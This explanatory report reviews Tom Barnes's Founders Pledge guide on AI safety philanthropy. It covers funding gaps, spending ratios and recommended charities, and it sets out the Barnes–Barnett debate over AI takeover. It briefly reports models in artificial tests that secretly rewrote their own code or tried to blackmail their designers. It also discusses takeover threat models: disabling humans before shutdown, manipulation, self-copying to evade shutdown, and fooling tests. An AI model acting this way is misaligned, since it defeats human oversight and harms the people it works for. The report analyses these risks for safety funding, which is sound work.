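# Tom Barnes on AI safety funding gaps and philanthropic strategy

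## Who Tom Barnes is and what Founders Pledge does

Tom Barnes is a researcher best known for *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Philanthropists*, which the charity Founders Pledge published in June 2024. Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs on their giving, and Barnes wrote the guide for donors like them, who have large sums to give away and little time to study where the money should go. The guide is available as a 140-page technical report and in a condensed version. In it, Barnes argues that donors should pay for safety work that AI companies and governments neglect.

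### Career and public work

Barnes studied philosophy, politics and economics at Warwick and then interned at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that looks for effective ways to do good. According to his biography on the Founders Pledge website, he researched "various future issues" there. He joined Founders Pledge as a researcher in September 2021. In 2024 he worked for the UK government as an AI policy expert, on secondment from Founders Pledge.

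Barnes came away from the secondment convinced that advanced AI would soon become dangerous and that governments were unready for it, according to Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, the announcement that accompanied the guide. His view deserves some weight because he had just seen the work from the inside, but it is one person's impression of one government, formed within a few months. Britain was not slow to take an interest in AI safety, since it had hosted the first international summit on the subject in November 2023. If its officials were unready, officials in less interested countries probably were too, though Barnes did not see this at first hand.

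His current role is less clear. Founders Pledge still had a staff page for Barnes in June 2026, but the full staff list in its *Meet the team* from December 2025 does not include him. The September 2026 team list in its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* also omits him. That list consists of Matt Lerner (lead), Sammy Martin (applied researcher) and Eli Sepulveda (research assistant).

Apart from the guide, Barnes's public work on AI includes a forum post and a long interview. The post announced the guide on 21 June 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to use evidence and argument to do the most good with limited resources. It is short, giving six key points and naming four charities that Founders Pledge had recently evaluated. Most of the discussion below it came from one reader, Matthew Barnett, who disputed the guide's accounts of company incentives and of how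 AI systems might take power.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released the interview on 13 September 2024 as a podcast episode, *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World* (2024). It opens with how much the world spends on making AI more capable and on making it safe. About nineteen minutes then cover the race between AI companies, under the heading "is the classic story true?", and almost twenty-one cover how governments are preparing. The next topics are talks between the United States and China, failures of coordination and global resilience. The last is patient philanthropy, the practice of investing money now to give it away later, when it may do more good.

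### How Founders Pledge works

According to Founders Pledge's *A committed community*, David Goldberg and the rest of the founding team began in 2014 because they kept hearing that entrepreneurs wanted to give money away but lacked the time, resources and guidance to do it well. The charity launched in 2015 out of Founders Forum, a European network of technology entrepreneurs.

A founder's wealth is usually in private company shares, which are hard to sell. The pledge therefore comes due when the shares turn into money, normally because another firm buys the company or it lists on a stock exchange. According to Founders Pledge's *FAQ*, members who pledge future proceeds must promise at least 5% of them. The average is over 10%, and some serial entrepreneurs promise everything. Members who already have money can pledge a fixed sum instead. The pledge is personal, so no board or investor has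 to approve it, and it lapses if the member never makes money from the shares.

A founder who pledges 10% and sells a stake for $20 million owes $2 million to charity, but would owe nothing if the company had failed. Members can also set a rate that rises with the proceeds, such as 10% on the first $20 million and 50% on anything above it. On those terms, a $50 million sale would produce $17 million for charity ($2 million from the first $20 million and $15 million from the rest).

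Members can give their pledged money to any nonprofit in the world, including a foundation of their own. Donations to parties, candidates and political action committees do not count towards the pledge, but some donations to advocacy groups do, which matters to anyone who wants to influence AI policy. Founders Pledge advises members on where to give. Its researchers study a problem, evaluate the charities working on it and recommend some of them. Barnes's guide is a product of this process.

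Members who do not want to pick individual charities can give to a pooled fund, and staff decide on the grants. Founders Pledge has several such funds, for climate and other causes. When the United States suspended foreign aid in February 2025, it opened a Rapid Response Fund, which raised over $13 million in six months. The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, or GCR Fund, makes its AI grants.

Members can also use a donor-advised fund, which is roughly a charitable bank account. The donor pays in money or shares, usually gets the tax deduction at once, and decides later which charities should have the money. Founders Pledge runs its own fund of this kind. The money may never reach a charity, a problem that Goldberg has himself raised in public. In *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, Allardice and Goldberg (2026) put the money in American donor-advised funds at over $300 billion.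 They wrote that only about a quarter of it leaves the accounts in a given year, and that a substantial part of that quarter just moves into another such fund. American law requires private foundations to distribute at least 5% of their assets each year but sets no minimum for donor-advised funds. Nick Allardice heads GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, so both men lead organisations that would gain if donors gave sooner. Their criticism is still sound, and it applies to any promise of future giving.

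### Pledges and the money behind them

Founders Pledge's headline totals count what members have promised to give. In a June 2024 announcement, it reported more than $10 billion in pledges and more than $950 million in donations. By April 2025, according to its *Our story*, over 2,050 members had pledged more than $11.5 billion and given over $1.5 billion. The latest figures, in *Support our mission*, are more than 2,300 members, over $13.6 billion in pledges and $1.9 billion that has gone to charities and causes, or about 14 cents for every dollar pledged. Many members have not yet sold their companies and some never will, so the gap is not proof of bad faith, but the $13.6 billion should not be read as money available to fund proposals now.

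Yearly figures are a better guide to how much money Founders Pledge can direct. In 2025 it gained 241 new members and $1.5 billion in new pledges. Members moved $359 million into the charitable sector that year, with a little over half, $193 million, going to opportunities that its researchers recommend. That is a high share, given that members don't have to follow the advice.

Only part of the giving that Founders Pledge recommends relates to AI. The 2025 results in its *Funding high-impact global change* include treatment for parasitic worms, infant vaccination and research on clean-energy staffing at the US Department of Energy. Its largest grant so far to a recommended organisation was $23 million, made in December 2025 to DEPLOY/US, an American climate group.

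AI founders may change these proportions. In April 2026 David Silver, who used to lead DeepMind's reinforcement learning team, launched Ineffable Intelligence, a company that had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. He promised to use Founders Pledge to give away everything he makes from his shares. Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) described this as the biggest pledge in the charity's history and likely to amount to "multiple billions".

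The whole company was worth $5.1 billion and Silver owns only part of it, so the estimate of several billion dollars for charity would require a very large personal stake or a lot of growth. If the company fails, the pledge is void. It is also unclear whether the $13.6 billion total includes Silver's pledge, because Founders Pledge was already publishing that figure in May 2026 and it may leave out pledges made later that year.

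This money is also awkward because Barnes warns in the guide that companies are racing to build powerful AI without appropriate caution. Ineffable Intelligence aims, in its own words, to "make first contact with superintelligence", and its investors include Google and Nvidia. The largest pledge Founders Pledge has ever received will therefore pay out only if a company in that race does well. Silver made the pledge almost two years after the guide appeared, so it cannot have influenced what Barnes wrote. Like any other member, Silver may give to any cause, and the standard pledge does not reserve any money for AI safety.

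### The terms Barnes uses

Barnes calls the technology that worries him "advanced AI". A reader of the forum post who hadn't seen the term before asked how it differed from the more common terms frontier AI (usually the most capable systems of the day), artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) and artificial superintelligence (AI that would far surpass them). Barnes replied that he was "somewhat loose with definitions here". He meant effectively the same thing as "transformative AI", and was deliberately not being prescriptive except where a definition became important.

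Transformative AI usually refers to AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever the system looks like inside and whether or not it resembles a human mind. Defining the term by its effects is sensible in a guide to giving, since donors care about what the technology does to people. But Barnes's forecast in the guide describes abilities. He writes that "general, highly capable" systems will probably arrive within a couple of decades and possibly within a few years. A system could have those abilities for some time before society changed much, so the looseness of the term could leave two readers disagreeing about whether the forecast had come true.

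Founders Pledge uses the term "global catastrophic risk" for worldwide dangers that could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. Its programme on these risks covers AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics, while climate change has a separate programme. An existential catastrophe is a narrower category, meaning an event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. A war that killed 500 million people would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one, because the survivors might well rebuild. The distinction matters to donors because someone who doubts that AI will end humanity may still think a smaller disaster is likely enough to be worth paying to prevent.

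Neglectedness is how little money and attention a problem receives relative to its importance. It matters because of diminishing returns, since the first people to work on a problem tend to take the best opportunities and later arrivals find less to do. A common simplification in this field is that each doubling of spending on a problem does about the same amount of good. On that assumption, an extra $1 million does nearly a hundred times as much good in a field that has $10 million as in an equally important field that has $1 billion. But a very small field may lack the trained people to use the extra million, so the first grants would do less than the formula predicts.

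A funding gap is worthwhile work that would go ahead if it had more money. A donor fills one only if somebody is ready to do the work and no other funder would have paid for it. Suppose a research group wants to hire a third scientist and has found a good candidate, but cannot afford the salary. A donor who pays it has filled a gap if the post would otherwise have stayed empty. If a large foundation was about to pay, the donor has only saved the foundation money, and the real effect of the gift is whatever the foundation does with the savings.

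The second condition is hard to check when a few big foundations dominate a field, as they do here. Founders Pledge tries to meet it by looking for work that the largest funders are too slow, too politically constrained, or too closely associated with particular actors to support. It calls its independence a strategic asset. But in April 2025 it counted among its supporters Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), one of the largest funders of AI safety. Founders Pledge is therefore only partly independent, though this does not make its grant choices wrong.

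A problem may be badly neglected and still have no funding gap this year, because nobody has a workable project. There may also be gaps in a well-funded field if its main funders won't fill them. At the start of the podcast, Barnes compares what the world spends on AI capabilities with what it spends on safety. This comparison is evidence of neglect, but to show a funding gap he also needs to identify particular organisations that could use more money well.

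## Why Barnes thinks donors must step in, and how large the gap is

Barnes's case for private funding of AI safety starts from his forecast that highly capable AI will probably come within two decades, perhaps much sooner. He argues that such systems will upend the existing order and could cause a catastrophe. In his view, the companies building them are racing each other with too little caution, and governments lack the resources and skills to restrain these companies. Governments are also vulnerable to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules come to serve the industry. Barnes concludes that philanthropists "can and must step in".

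If companies and governments are both failing, important work is going undone, but a donor also needs some reason to think that charity can do it. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, provides some evidence in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which lists results from ten years of its grants. It funded Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that testers now use to check new models before release. It also supported Redwood Research, a nonprofit that designs safety measures meant to work even if an AI system tries to get around them, and the UK AI Security Institute has since taken up the same line of research. Coefficient Giving chose these examples from its own successes, so the list isn't impartial, but others went on to use this work, and many grants don't have results that specific.

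### How soon and how dangerous

Barnes made his forecast in June 2024, and the early end of his range looks more plausible now. By October 2025, according to Coefficient Giving, leading AI systems were beating human experts at virology tasks relevant to creating new pathogens. Specialists and skilled forecasters had estimated in a survey that AI able to match top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold by 2028. Models reached some of those abilities within months. In Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), Sammy Martin writes that Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, can break into computer networks on its own.

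The fivefold figure is a judgement, not a measurement. These examples concern people using AI to do harm, but Barnes also worries about AI systems that act against people. In the full report, he writes that developers must give a powerful system an "aligned" objective, roughly one that matches what people want, and get the system to adopt it, both "on the first try". He reasons that humans would shut down a system they caught misbehaving, so a misaligned system would try to disable the humans first.

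Matthew Barnett disputed this in the comments under Barnes's forum post. If "first try" means that the first general AI to go wrong will kill everyone, Barnett expects the claim to be false, because early general systems will be too weak to overpower humanity. He expects developers to see many systems fail, and to learn from the failures, before AI becomes more powerful than everyone else combined. If "first try" means only that society cannot withdraw AI once it is in wide use, he argues that the same is true of electricity and the internet, and that this alone is not enough to decide which AI policy to adopt.

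So far, events have supported Barnett's view. Coefficient Giving mentions models that secretly rewrote their own code, or tried to blackmail their designers, in artificial tests. Those were failed attempts at alignment that did no damage. But at some point there may be a system that could defeat humanity if it tried to, and nobody can rehearse that situation safely. A model that behaves well while it is weak may behave differently once it is strong. Barnett says that building such a system would be better called a "last try", but the problem is the same under either name. His objection is still a reason to think disaster is less likely, provided that somebody studies the early failures and acts on them.

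Barnett also criticised Barnes's account of how an AI might take power. Barnes lists hacking, manipulating or coercing people, gaining political influence, siphoning money out of financial markets and inventing dangerous technologies. Barnett replied that an AI with goals of its own could also trade, compromise and use the legal system, as people usually do. People do not share all their goals either, which is why they need criminal law. He compared AI systems to genetically engineered humans who become cleverer over time. These humans would take jobs inside the legal system, so the law would get better at policing clever behaviour as it spread.

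The comparison is weak in one respect. People obey the law partly because no individual is strong enough to defy everyone else, and an AI that was strong enough would have less to gain from compromise. If AI systems also work in the courts and the police, the law will restrain AI only as long as those systems are reliable, and their reliability is what is in doubt. Barnett is still right that this part of the argument is incomplete. Barnes needed to show that a power-seeking AI would probably break the law, but he only listed ways it could.

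Barnes did not reply to Barnett in the thread. The two objections should make a donor less confident that AI will seize power, which matters most to someone choosing between AI safety and, say, malaria nets. If the chance of an AI takeover is half what Barnes thinks, work that only prevents takeovers is worth about half as much. Work against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks keeps its value, because those dangers come from people.

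### Why companies might spend too little on safety

In the condensed version of the guide, Barnes explains company behaviour in terms of negative externalities. These are harms that an activity imposes on outsiders, as when a chemical company pollutes a river or the failure of a large bank damages the whole economy. AI companies stand to make enormous profits while society bears the harm. Competition makes this worse, because even a well-meaning company has less to spend on safety when it is struggling to keep up. Barnes accepts that companies will take some precautions, but he expects them to underinvest.

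Barnett answered that a product that kills everyone also kills its developers. Because they share the existential risk, it is unclear that developers have any incentive to race dangerously if they are rational and know all the relevant facts. He thinks the main problem is ignorance, because nobody can easily predict AI's long-term effects on the world. The remedy depends on who is right. A large externality would call for a tax on AI development, or regulation with a similar effect, while ignorance calls for research into how AI is likely to unfold.

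But a company's staff bear only part of the risk they create. Suppose that skipping a safety test makes the company's 1,000 staff very rich, but adds a one-in-1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected toll is eight million deaths, only one of them among the staff. Some rational, well-informed people would accept that chance of death in return for a fortune. Everyone else would run the same risk for little or no gain, so nearly all the expected harm is still an externality.

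Rivalry weakens the incentive further, because a company that holds back is still exposed to whatever its competitors build. Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI* describes the same problem between countries. Two governments may both prefer to go slowly, but if neither can see what the other is doing, each may assume the worst and hurry. In the 1950s, American experts led a sprint to build long-range missiles because they were mistakenly convinced that the Soviet Union had a stockpile. A 1961 intelligence estimate revealed that the Soviets had only four when the sprint began, while the Americans had about forty.

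More recent evidence comes from the AI companies' own staff. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Few people know more about the technology, and their request is what one would expect if each company feared losing ground by stopping alone. However, signing took little effort and committed nobody to a slowdown.

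Barnes has the stronger argument here, though Barnett's diagnosis is a useful guide to what donors should fund. Research on where AI is heading benefits every company and government that reads it, so no single company has much reason to pay for enough of it. Donors could fill that gap even if Barnett were entirely right about company incentives.

### Whether governments still fall short

Barnes's premise about governments has dated more than his others. When the guide came out, Founders Pledge wrote that governments had "failed to act decisively". Two years later, Martin's account for Founders Pledge described governments taking action. The EU AI Office was due to become the first regulator with binding enforcement powers over frontier AI on 2 August 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order directing the US government to test frontier models for hacking ability before their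 release, with developers giving agencies up to 30 days of early access. Martin treats it as settled that sufficiently capable models force governments to respond, whatever their politics, and asks only whether the response is good enough.

Government testing of AI probably isn't adequate yet. The testing that Martin describes in the American order covers hacking but not biological weapons or AI systems that resist human control. The British and American testing institutes operate on a voluntary basis, and political support for the British one has weakened. All these bodies are small, and according to Martin they need outside expertise "simply to fulfil their basic mandates". He warns that without better tests and results that agencies can compare, the new rules will produce only the appearance of safety. Martin was explaining why his fund had paid outside groups to help, so he had an interest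 in finding a shortage. Still, a shortage of specialists at new regulators is easy to believe, because AI companies want to hire the same people.

Barnes's premise therefore still holds, but in a narrower form. In 2024 he could say that governments had barely acted, whereas the complaint now is that they have taken on duties they cannot fully carry out. This makes it more pressing to ask why charity should pay for work that a government has ordered and could fund from taxes. Donors can act faster, which is a decent reason for a year or two, because public budgets and hiring are slow and new models appear every few months. After that, steady donations might let governments avoid paying.

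The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that philanthropists' and governments' interest in existential risk ended up tying governments more closely to the industry. Most of the resulting safety efforts were voluntary and led by companies, and firms such as Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, helped set standards at the British and American institutes. If this is right, it is a problem for Barnes's point about capture, because donors who want to protect governments from capture may have contributed to it. The criticism applies most to projects that rely on companies' goodwill, and much less to paying for independent testers who work for a regulator with binding powers, because a regulator with no experts of its own would otherwise have to ask the companies.

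### How much more the world spends on capabilities

According to Founders Pledge, Barnes's employer, in 2023 the world invested $250 in making AI systems more powerful for every $1 it spent on making them safe. This is the organization's best-known figure on the gap, but it comes from an article with no named author, so it should not be credited to Barnes. Neither his forum post nor the written summary of his podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute gives such a ratio.

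Founders Pledge explains in a footnote how it estimated the capabilities side of the ratio. It took the $45 billion invested in AI by 29 September 2023, according to the *State of AI Report*, an annual industry review, and added $15 billion for the last quarter. It also took the review's figure for generative AI, which it used to represent the most advanced work, and added 25% for the rest of the year. The footnote doesn't show how the two figures fit together, and it includes no source for the safety side. If the ratio is based on the $60 billion total, it implies safety spending of about $240 million, or less if it is based on generative AI alone.

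Investment is also a loose measure of capabilities spending, because money put into an AI company pays for sales staff and customer support as well as research. Choices like these can greatly change the answer, as an example with 2026 figures shows. Estimates suggest that eleven philanthropic funders will give about $1.8 billion to AI safety this year. The largest technology companies plan to spend roughly $700 billion on data centres, equipment and other capital projects. Much of that will serve existing customers, so the example assumes that only a tenth goes towards developing more capable models. It also assumes that the companies' own safety teams cost $2 billion. Both assumptions were chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

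| Capabilities spending | Compared with philanthropy alone ($1.8 billion) | Compared with philanthropy and company safety teams ($3.8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| All capital spending ($700 billion) | about 390 to 1 | about 180 to 1 |
| Development of more capable models only ($70 billion) | about 39 to 1 | about 18 to 1 |

The ratio falls by a factor of more than twenty even though actual spending doesn't change. Capabilities spending is far larger than safety spending in all four cases, so Barnes's general point holds, but anyone who quotes a single ratio should explain what it counts.

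Even if people agreed on the ratio, it would be poor evidence about the value of another donation. A city spends far more on buildings than on fire inspectors, and nobody thinks the two budgets should match. If technology companies doubled their capital spending, the ratio would double, but a safety laboratory would have no more good projects than before.

Founders Pledge estimates that unofficial diplomacy between the United States and rival powers gets only $1 million to $4 million a year from philanthropy, so another $1 million would increase the total by 25% to 100%. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists gave about twenty times as much to fight climate change in 2023 as they gave to AI safety in 2024. Climate giving was roughly $9 billion to $15 billion, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety.

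### Who pays now, and what is scarce

Philanthropic funding for AI safety is growing very fast. The same funders gave about $540 million in 2025, so $1.8 billion in 2026 would be more than three times as much. Both totals are rough because funders sometimes give to one another, which causes double counting. Part of the 2026 figure also assumes that giving in the second half of the year will match the first.

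Coefficient Giving supplied about $400 million, nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It expects to give about $1 billion in 2026, but its share should fall to a little over half because other funders are growing too. These include Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

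AI safety's dependence on one donor, Good Ventures, creates opportunities for others. Coefficient Giving reported in 2025 that it could typically recommend grants to other donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants Good Ventures was still willing to make. Good Ventures turns down some promising work that is a poor fit for it, such as the work of conservative policy groups. A group working on European policy may have more influence if its money visibly comes from Europeans. Many charities also limit how much they take from a single source. If a charity wants at least half its budget to come from donors other than Good Ventures, a new donor's $200,000 allows it to accept another $200,000 from Good Ventures.

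Coefficient Giving also admitted that it had been slow to see that better AI was making technical safety research more worthwhile, and that it was having to catch up. The two-to-five estimate is its own judgement, and it wants more donors to come to it for advice. Even so, this is a better argument for independent giving than any spending ratio, because it identifies work that the main funder will not or should not pay for. Michael Dickens found another such area when he reviewed 34 fields of work and 77 organisations for Rethink Priorities. He thinks advocacy to get policies put into practice is neglected. American law makes it hard for private foundations to pay for lobbying, so individual donors have an advantage there.

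Much more money may come from the founders and staff of AI companies. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (2026) reported that Anthropic's founders had promised most of their fortunes to philanthropy and that staff had also pledged company shares. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, the founders' promised shares were worth around $38 billion. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of where such wealth might go, $6.84 billion a year reaches AI safety on a strict definition, nearly four times the 2026 total. Its creator calls it "a scenario model, not a forecast", since the result depends on share prices, when the owners can sell and which causes they choose.

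The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and the money could sit for years in the donor-advised funds that Allardice and Goldberg criticise. Donors whose wealth comes from an AI company may also be reluctant to fund the company's critics, or campaigns for rules that would reduce its value. Large donations from them could leave technical research well funded but political work still short of money.

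People who can spend money well may already be scarcer than money. Probably only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in size over about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. A member of the team judged that the money was doing about as much good per dollar as before. If so, good projects had been waiting for someone to assess them, and another large donation would not have helped much without more evaluators. Nobody knows how long the supply of good projects would last if spending tripled again.

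This is a reason for donors to use their own judgement, or pay for someone else's, rather than give more to the big funders. When entrepreneurs rely on Barnes's judgement, the value of their donations depends heavily on how well he chooses.

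## What Barnes advises donors to fund

Barnes recommends four areas to donors, and Founders Pledge recommended one charity for each. It recommended the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for making society resilient to AI disasters, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) for improving governments' capacity to deal with AI, the Effective Institutions Project for coordinating the major players, and FAR AI for technical safety research.

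Founders Pledge had chosen all four charities before the guide came out. According to its *Research database*, it recommended the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in August 2023 and the other three between February and May 2024. The guide therefore probably sorted existing recommendations under Barnes's areas, and some of the charities would fit just as well under another heading. The database gives no author for the four recommendations, so this report credits them to Founders Pledge rather than to Barnes.

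### Resilience and defence in depth

In Founders Pledge's condensed guide, Barnes describes resilience work as planning for the worst case, in which attempts to prevent an AI threat have failed. He gives contingency plans and shutdown mechanisms as examples. He compares the plans to pandemic preparedness and to nuclear wargaming, in which officials act out a crisis to test their response. A plan for AI would have to specify who can order a data centre to close, what evidence would justify the order, and how hospitals and banks that relied on the system would keep working. A shutdown mechanism is the equipment and organisation needed to carry out the order.

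Barnes wants to be able to stop a system that is already running, whereas the brake that AI company employees asked for in July 2026 would slow the development of new systems.

Hannah Yang set out the reasoning for resilience more fully in Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks*, a post from December 2024. Yang starts from fire safety. A careful owner follows rules that make a fire unlikely, but also installs smoke alarms, keeps extinguishers within reach and plans an evacuation. Engineers call this defence in depth, because the building stays protected when any one measure fails. Yang applies the idea to AI in three layers:

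- **Prevention** lowers the chance of a local catastrophe, which here means that somebody deploys a dangerous AI system.
- **Response** lowers the chance that the catastrophe becomes global because the system gains widespread power.
- **Resilience** lowers the chance that a global catastrophe becomes an existential one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that prevention has a 10% chance of failing, that response has a 20% chance of failing if prevention fails, and that resilience has a 10% chance of failing if both fail. An existential catastrophe requires all three failures, so its probability is 10% × 20% × 10%, or 0.2%. Halving any one of the three chances halves that probability.

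| | Local catastrophe | Global catastrophe | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Prevention fails half as often | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Response fails half as often | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Resilience fails half as often | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |

A donor who cares only about existential catastrophe should therefore fund whichever layer is cheapest to improve. One who also wants to avoid smaller disasters has a reason to prefer prevention, because it is the only layer that makes all three outcomes less likely.

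So the case for resilience depends on its being cheaper to improve. Yang argues that funders have neglected it, because most of the money and attention goes to prevention. Neglect suggests that some easy opportunities remain but does not prove it. Yang also argues that competition between companies and between countries will make prevention steadily harder, while resilience can build on existing crisis management and needs less technical knowledge of AI. Yang adds that many of the same measures would help in a pandemic or a nuclear crisis unrelated to AI. These are good reasons to look for projects, but Yang does not estimate what any layer would cost to improve, so they do not prove that resilience is better value for money.

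Resilience has also attracted more interest since Yang wrote. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international list of research priorities, has a chapter on societal resilience alongside its chapters on risk assessment, system development and control. Jackson (2026), writing for the think tank RAND in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argued that resilience should be a core element of national AI strategy. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* also draws the comparison with fire, and adds hydrants and building codes to it. This interest may not have brought more money, but a donor in late 2026 should check whether the field is still as empty as it looked in 2024.

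Each percentage in this arithmetic has to be the chance that a layer fails *after the earlier layers have failed*, and an AI system that can fool its developers' tests may also be able to evade a shutdown. If response then fails 60% of the time and resilience 50%, the chance of existential catastrophe is 3%, fifteen times the original figure.

### Could anything stop an AI that had escaped?

Founders Pledge says resilience measures should raise the "takeover threshold", the level of capability at which an AI system could disempower humanity. One way is to train officials and other key people to resist bribery, blackmail and manipulation. Governments could also keep AI out of nuclear weapons control and critical infrastructure, and fix weaknesses in pandemic defences that a hostile system might exploit. Yang also includes shutdown mechanisms, although the post's own definitions place stopping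 a system before it spreads in the response layer. The list uses "resilience" to mean almost anything that helps after a dangerous system is in use.

The most unusual suggestion is to give misaligned AI systems a reason to cooperate, perhaps by guaranteeing them some resources. This resembles Barnett's point that an AI with its own goals might trade with people instead of fighting them. The AI would have to believe that humans would keep the agreement, and humans would need a way to check whether the AI was keeping it.

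These measures may do little against a very capable AI that has already escaped control. It could copy itself to other computers before anyone reached the switch, and a training course would not protect an official from a manipulator far cleverer than any human. Raising the capability an AI would need for a takeover might not delay one for long either. If resilience measures quadrupled that requirement, and AI capability doubled every six months, they would delay the danger by one year.

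Barnes comes closest to answering this in the full report. He writes that even if power-seeking systems are deployed, it is "not obvious that they would permanently disempower humanity", because someone may be able to stop them by literally or metaphorically "pulling the plug". That is true, but it gives little reason to expect that anyone could stop the strongest systems.

Barnett's criticism of the guide provides a better defence of resilience. He expects many weak systems to go wrong before a strong one does. If he is right, people will probably still be able to beat the first AI that escapes, and a shutdown plan that officials have practised could determine whether they do. Resilience would help most against moderately capable systems and people who misuse AI.

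Some measures would not require anyone to outwit the AI. In *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, a talk that FAR AI published, Maharaj (2025) proposed AI-free zones, back channels between people, and decentralised control of resources. The talk also covered warning systems and quarantine procedures. Maharaj looked for measures that carry little risk of their own and work at several scales, so a town could adopt some without waiting for a national government. These measures might keep people supplied and organised during a crisis, which is valuable even if it does not restore human control.

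### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

Founders Pledge paired this area with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that advises the government on extreme risks from AI and biology, and on how to manage such risks in general. According to Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, the think tank contributed to the 2023 Biological Security Strategy and to the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy, which mentions AI as a potential extreme risk. It also helped change the National Security Risk Assessment to look five years ahead instead of two. The longer period matters because an official who has to consider only the next two years can reasonably ignore an AI system that experts expect in four.

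Founders Pledge also argued that Britain is influential because OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have offices in London and other countries may copy British policy. This argument is weaker, since most of the leading companies are American and are mainly subject to American law. The centre's policy record is more persuasive, though many people contribute to a government strategy and it is hard to know what officials would have done without the centre.

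At the time of the evaluation, the centre had nine staff and wanted fifteen by 2025. It received $5.1 million in August 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support*, so it probably needed less money soon after the guide came out. Most of its work would fit equally well under Barnes's second area, government capacity.

### Government capacity

Governments that want to regulate AI need people who understand both the technology and the law. If a new act applies to "highly capable" models without defining the phrase, companies will argue that their models fall outside it, and a court may agree. A donor could pay for lawyers to work out a definition before the legislature votes.

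LawAI does this kind of work by researching possible rules, studying how earlier laws dealt with new technologies, advising policymakers on drafting and training lawyers. In *Institute for Law and AI (LawAI)*, Founders Pledge recommends it mainly because legislators need this expertise to write rules that are clear and can survive a legal challenge. People LawAI had trained had also gone on to influential policy jobs. Founders Pledge thought LawAI could use considerable extra funding, partly to hire operations staff and free up its researchers.

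LawAI (2026) reported more than 30 publications in 2025, including an article introducing "law-following AI", the idea of designing AI agents to obey the law. This is relevant to Barnett's suggestion that AI systems might pursue their goals lawfully, because LawAI treats lawful behaviour as something developers have to build in. The number of publications measures only activity, so a donor should ask which ones legislators used. LawAI also consults for industry, so anyone who shares Barnes's worry about regulatory capture should ask who pays for that work and how LawAI keeps it separate from its advice to governments.

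### Coordination between major players

Track 2 dialogues, in which experts or former officials from rival states talk unofficially, are one way to ease the mistrust that drives countries to race. Participants can discuss dangers and possible agreements without committing their governments to anything. Founders Pledge has helped fund such American-Chinese talks on extreme risks from frontier AI.

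The Effective Institutions Project works mostly on a different kind of coordination. According to Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*, it tries to unite rival factions in AI policy behind common reforms, and it connects AI companies with safety researchers. It also commissions reports on how bodies such as the US National Security Council could respond better to AI. It spends much of its effort educating donors. One workshop attracted funders who planned to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars for AI research and advocacy in 2024.

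Founders Pledge believed that no other organisation was trying to engage large mainstream donors and bring them together across these divides. If the workshop's participants had $300 million to give, moving just 1% of it to better projects would redirect $3 million. But Founders Pledge mostly described what the project had "the potential" to do, and named no grant or company decision that had changed because of it. This recommendation had the least evidence of results of the four.

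### Technical safety research

Technical researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and to find out when the systems will not. Founders Pledge calls safety a global public good, which companies have too little reason to pay for.

FAR AI works on making AI systems robust, aligning them with human values and testing them. One example, listed in Founders Pledge's *FAR AI*, is its research on the board game Go. Go programs had become far better than any human, but FAR AI's researchers found weaknesses in them that allowed a human player to win. An AI system can outperform everyone on ordinary tasks and still fail against an opponent who knows its weaknesses. That kind of failure would be much more serious in a system that guards a computer network.

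Founders Pledge recommended FAR AI because its research and its attempts to break models had influenced what the major AI companies studied. It had also brought Western and Chinese scientists together to discuss safety, which is arguably closer to Barnes's idea of coordinating global players than anything the Effective Institutions Project had done. Coefficient Giving and others then committed over $30 million to FAR AI during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, so a donor today would need to know what it still cannot afford.

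### Giving now or saving the money

Someone who agrees with Barnes about all four areas could still invest the money and give it away later. Founders Pledge's GCR Fund spends now, while its Patient Philanthropy Fund invests donations, possibly for decades, until they can do the most good. The patient fund also makes small grants, worth less than 1% of its value each year, to gain experience. One went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, according to Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge*.

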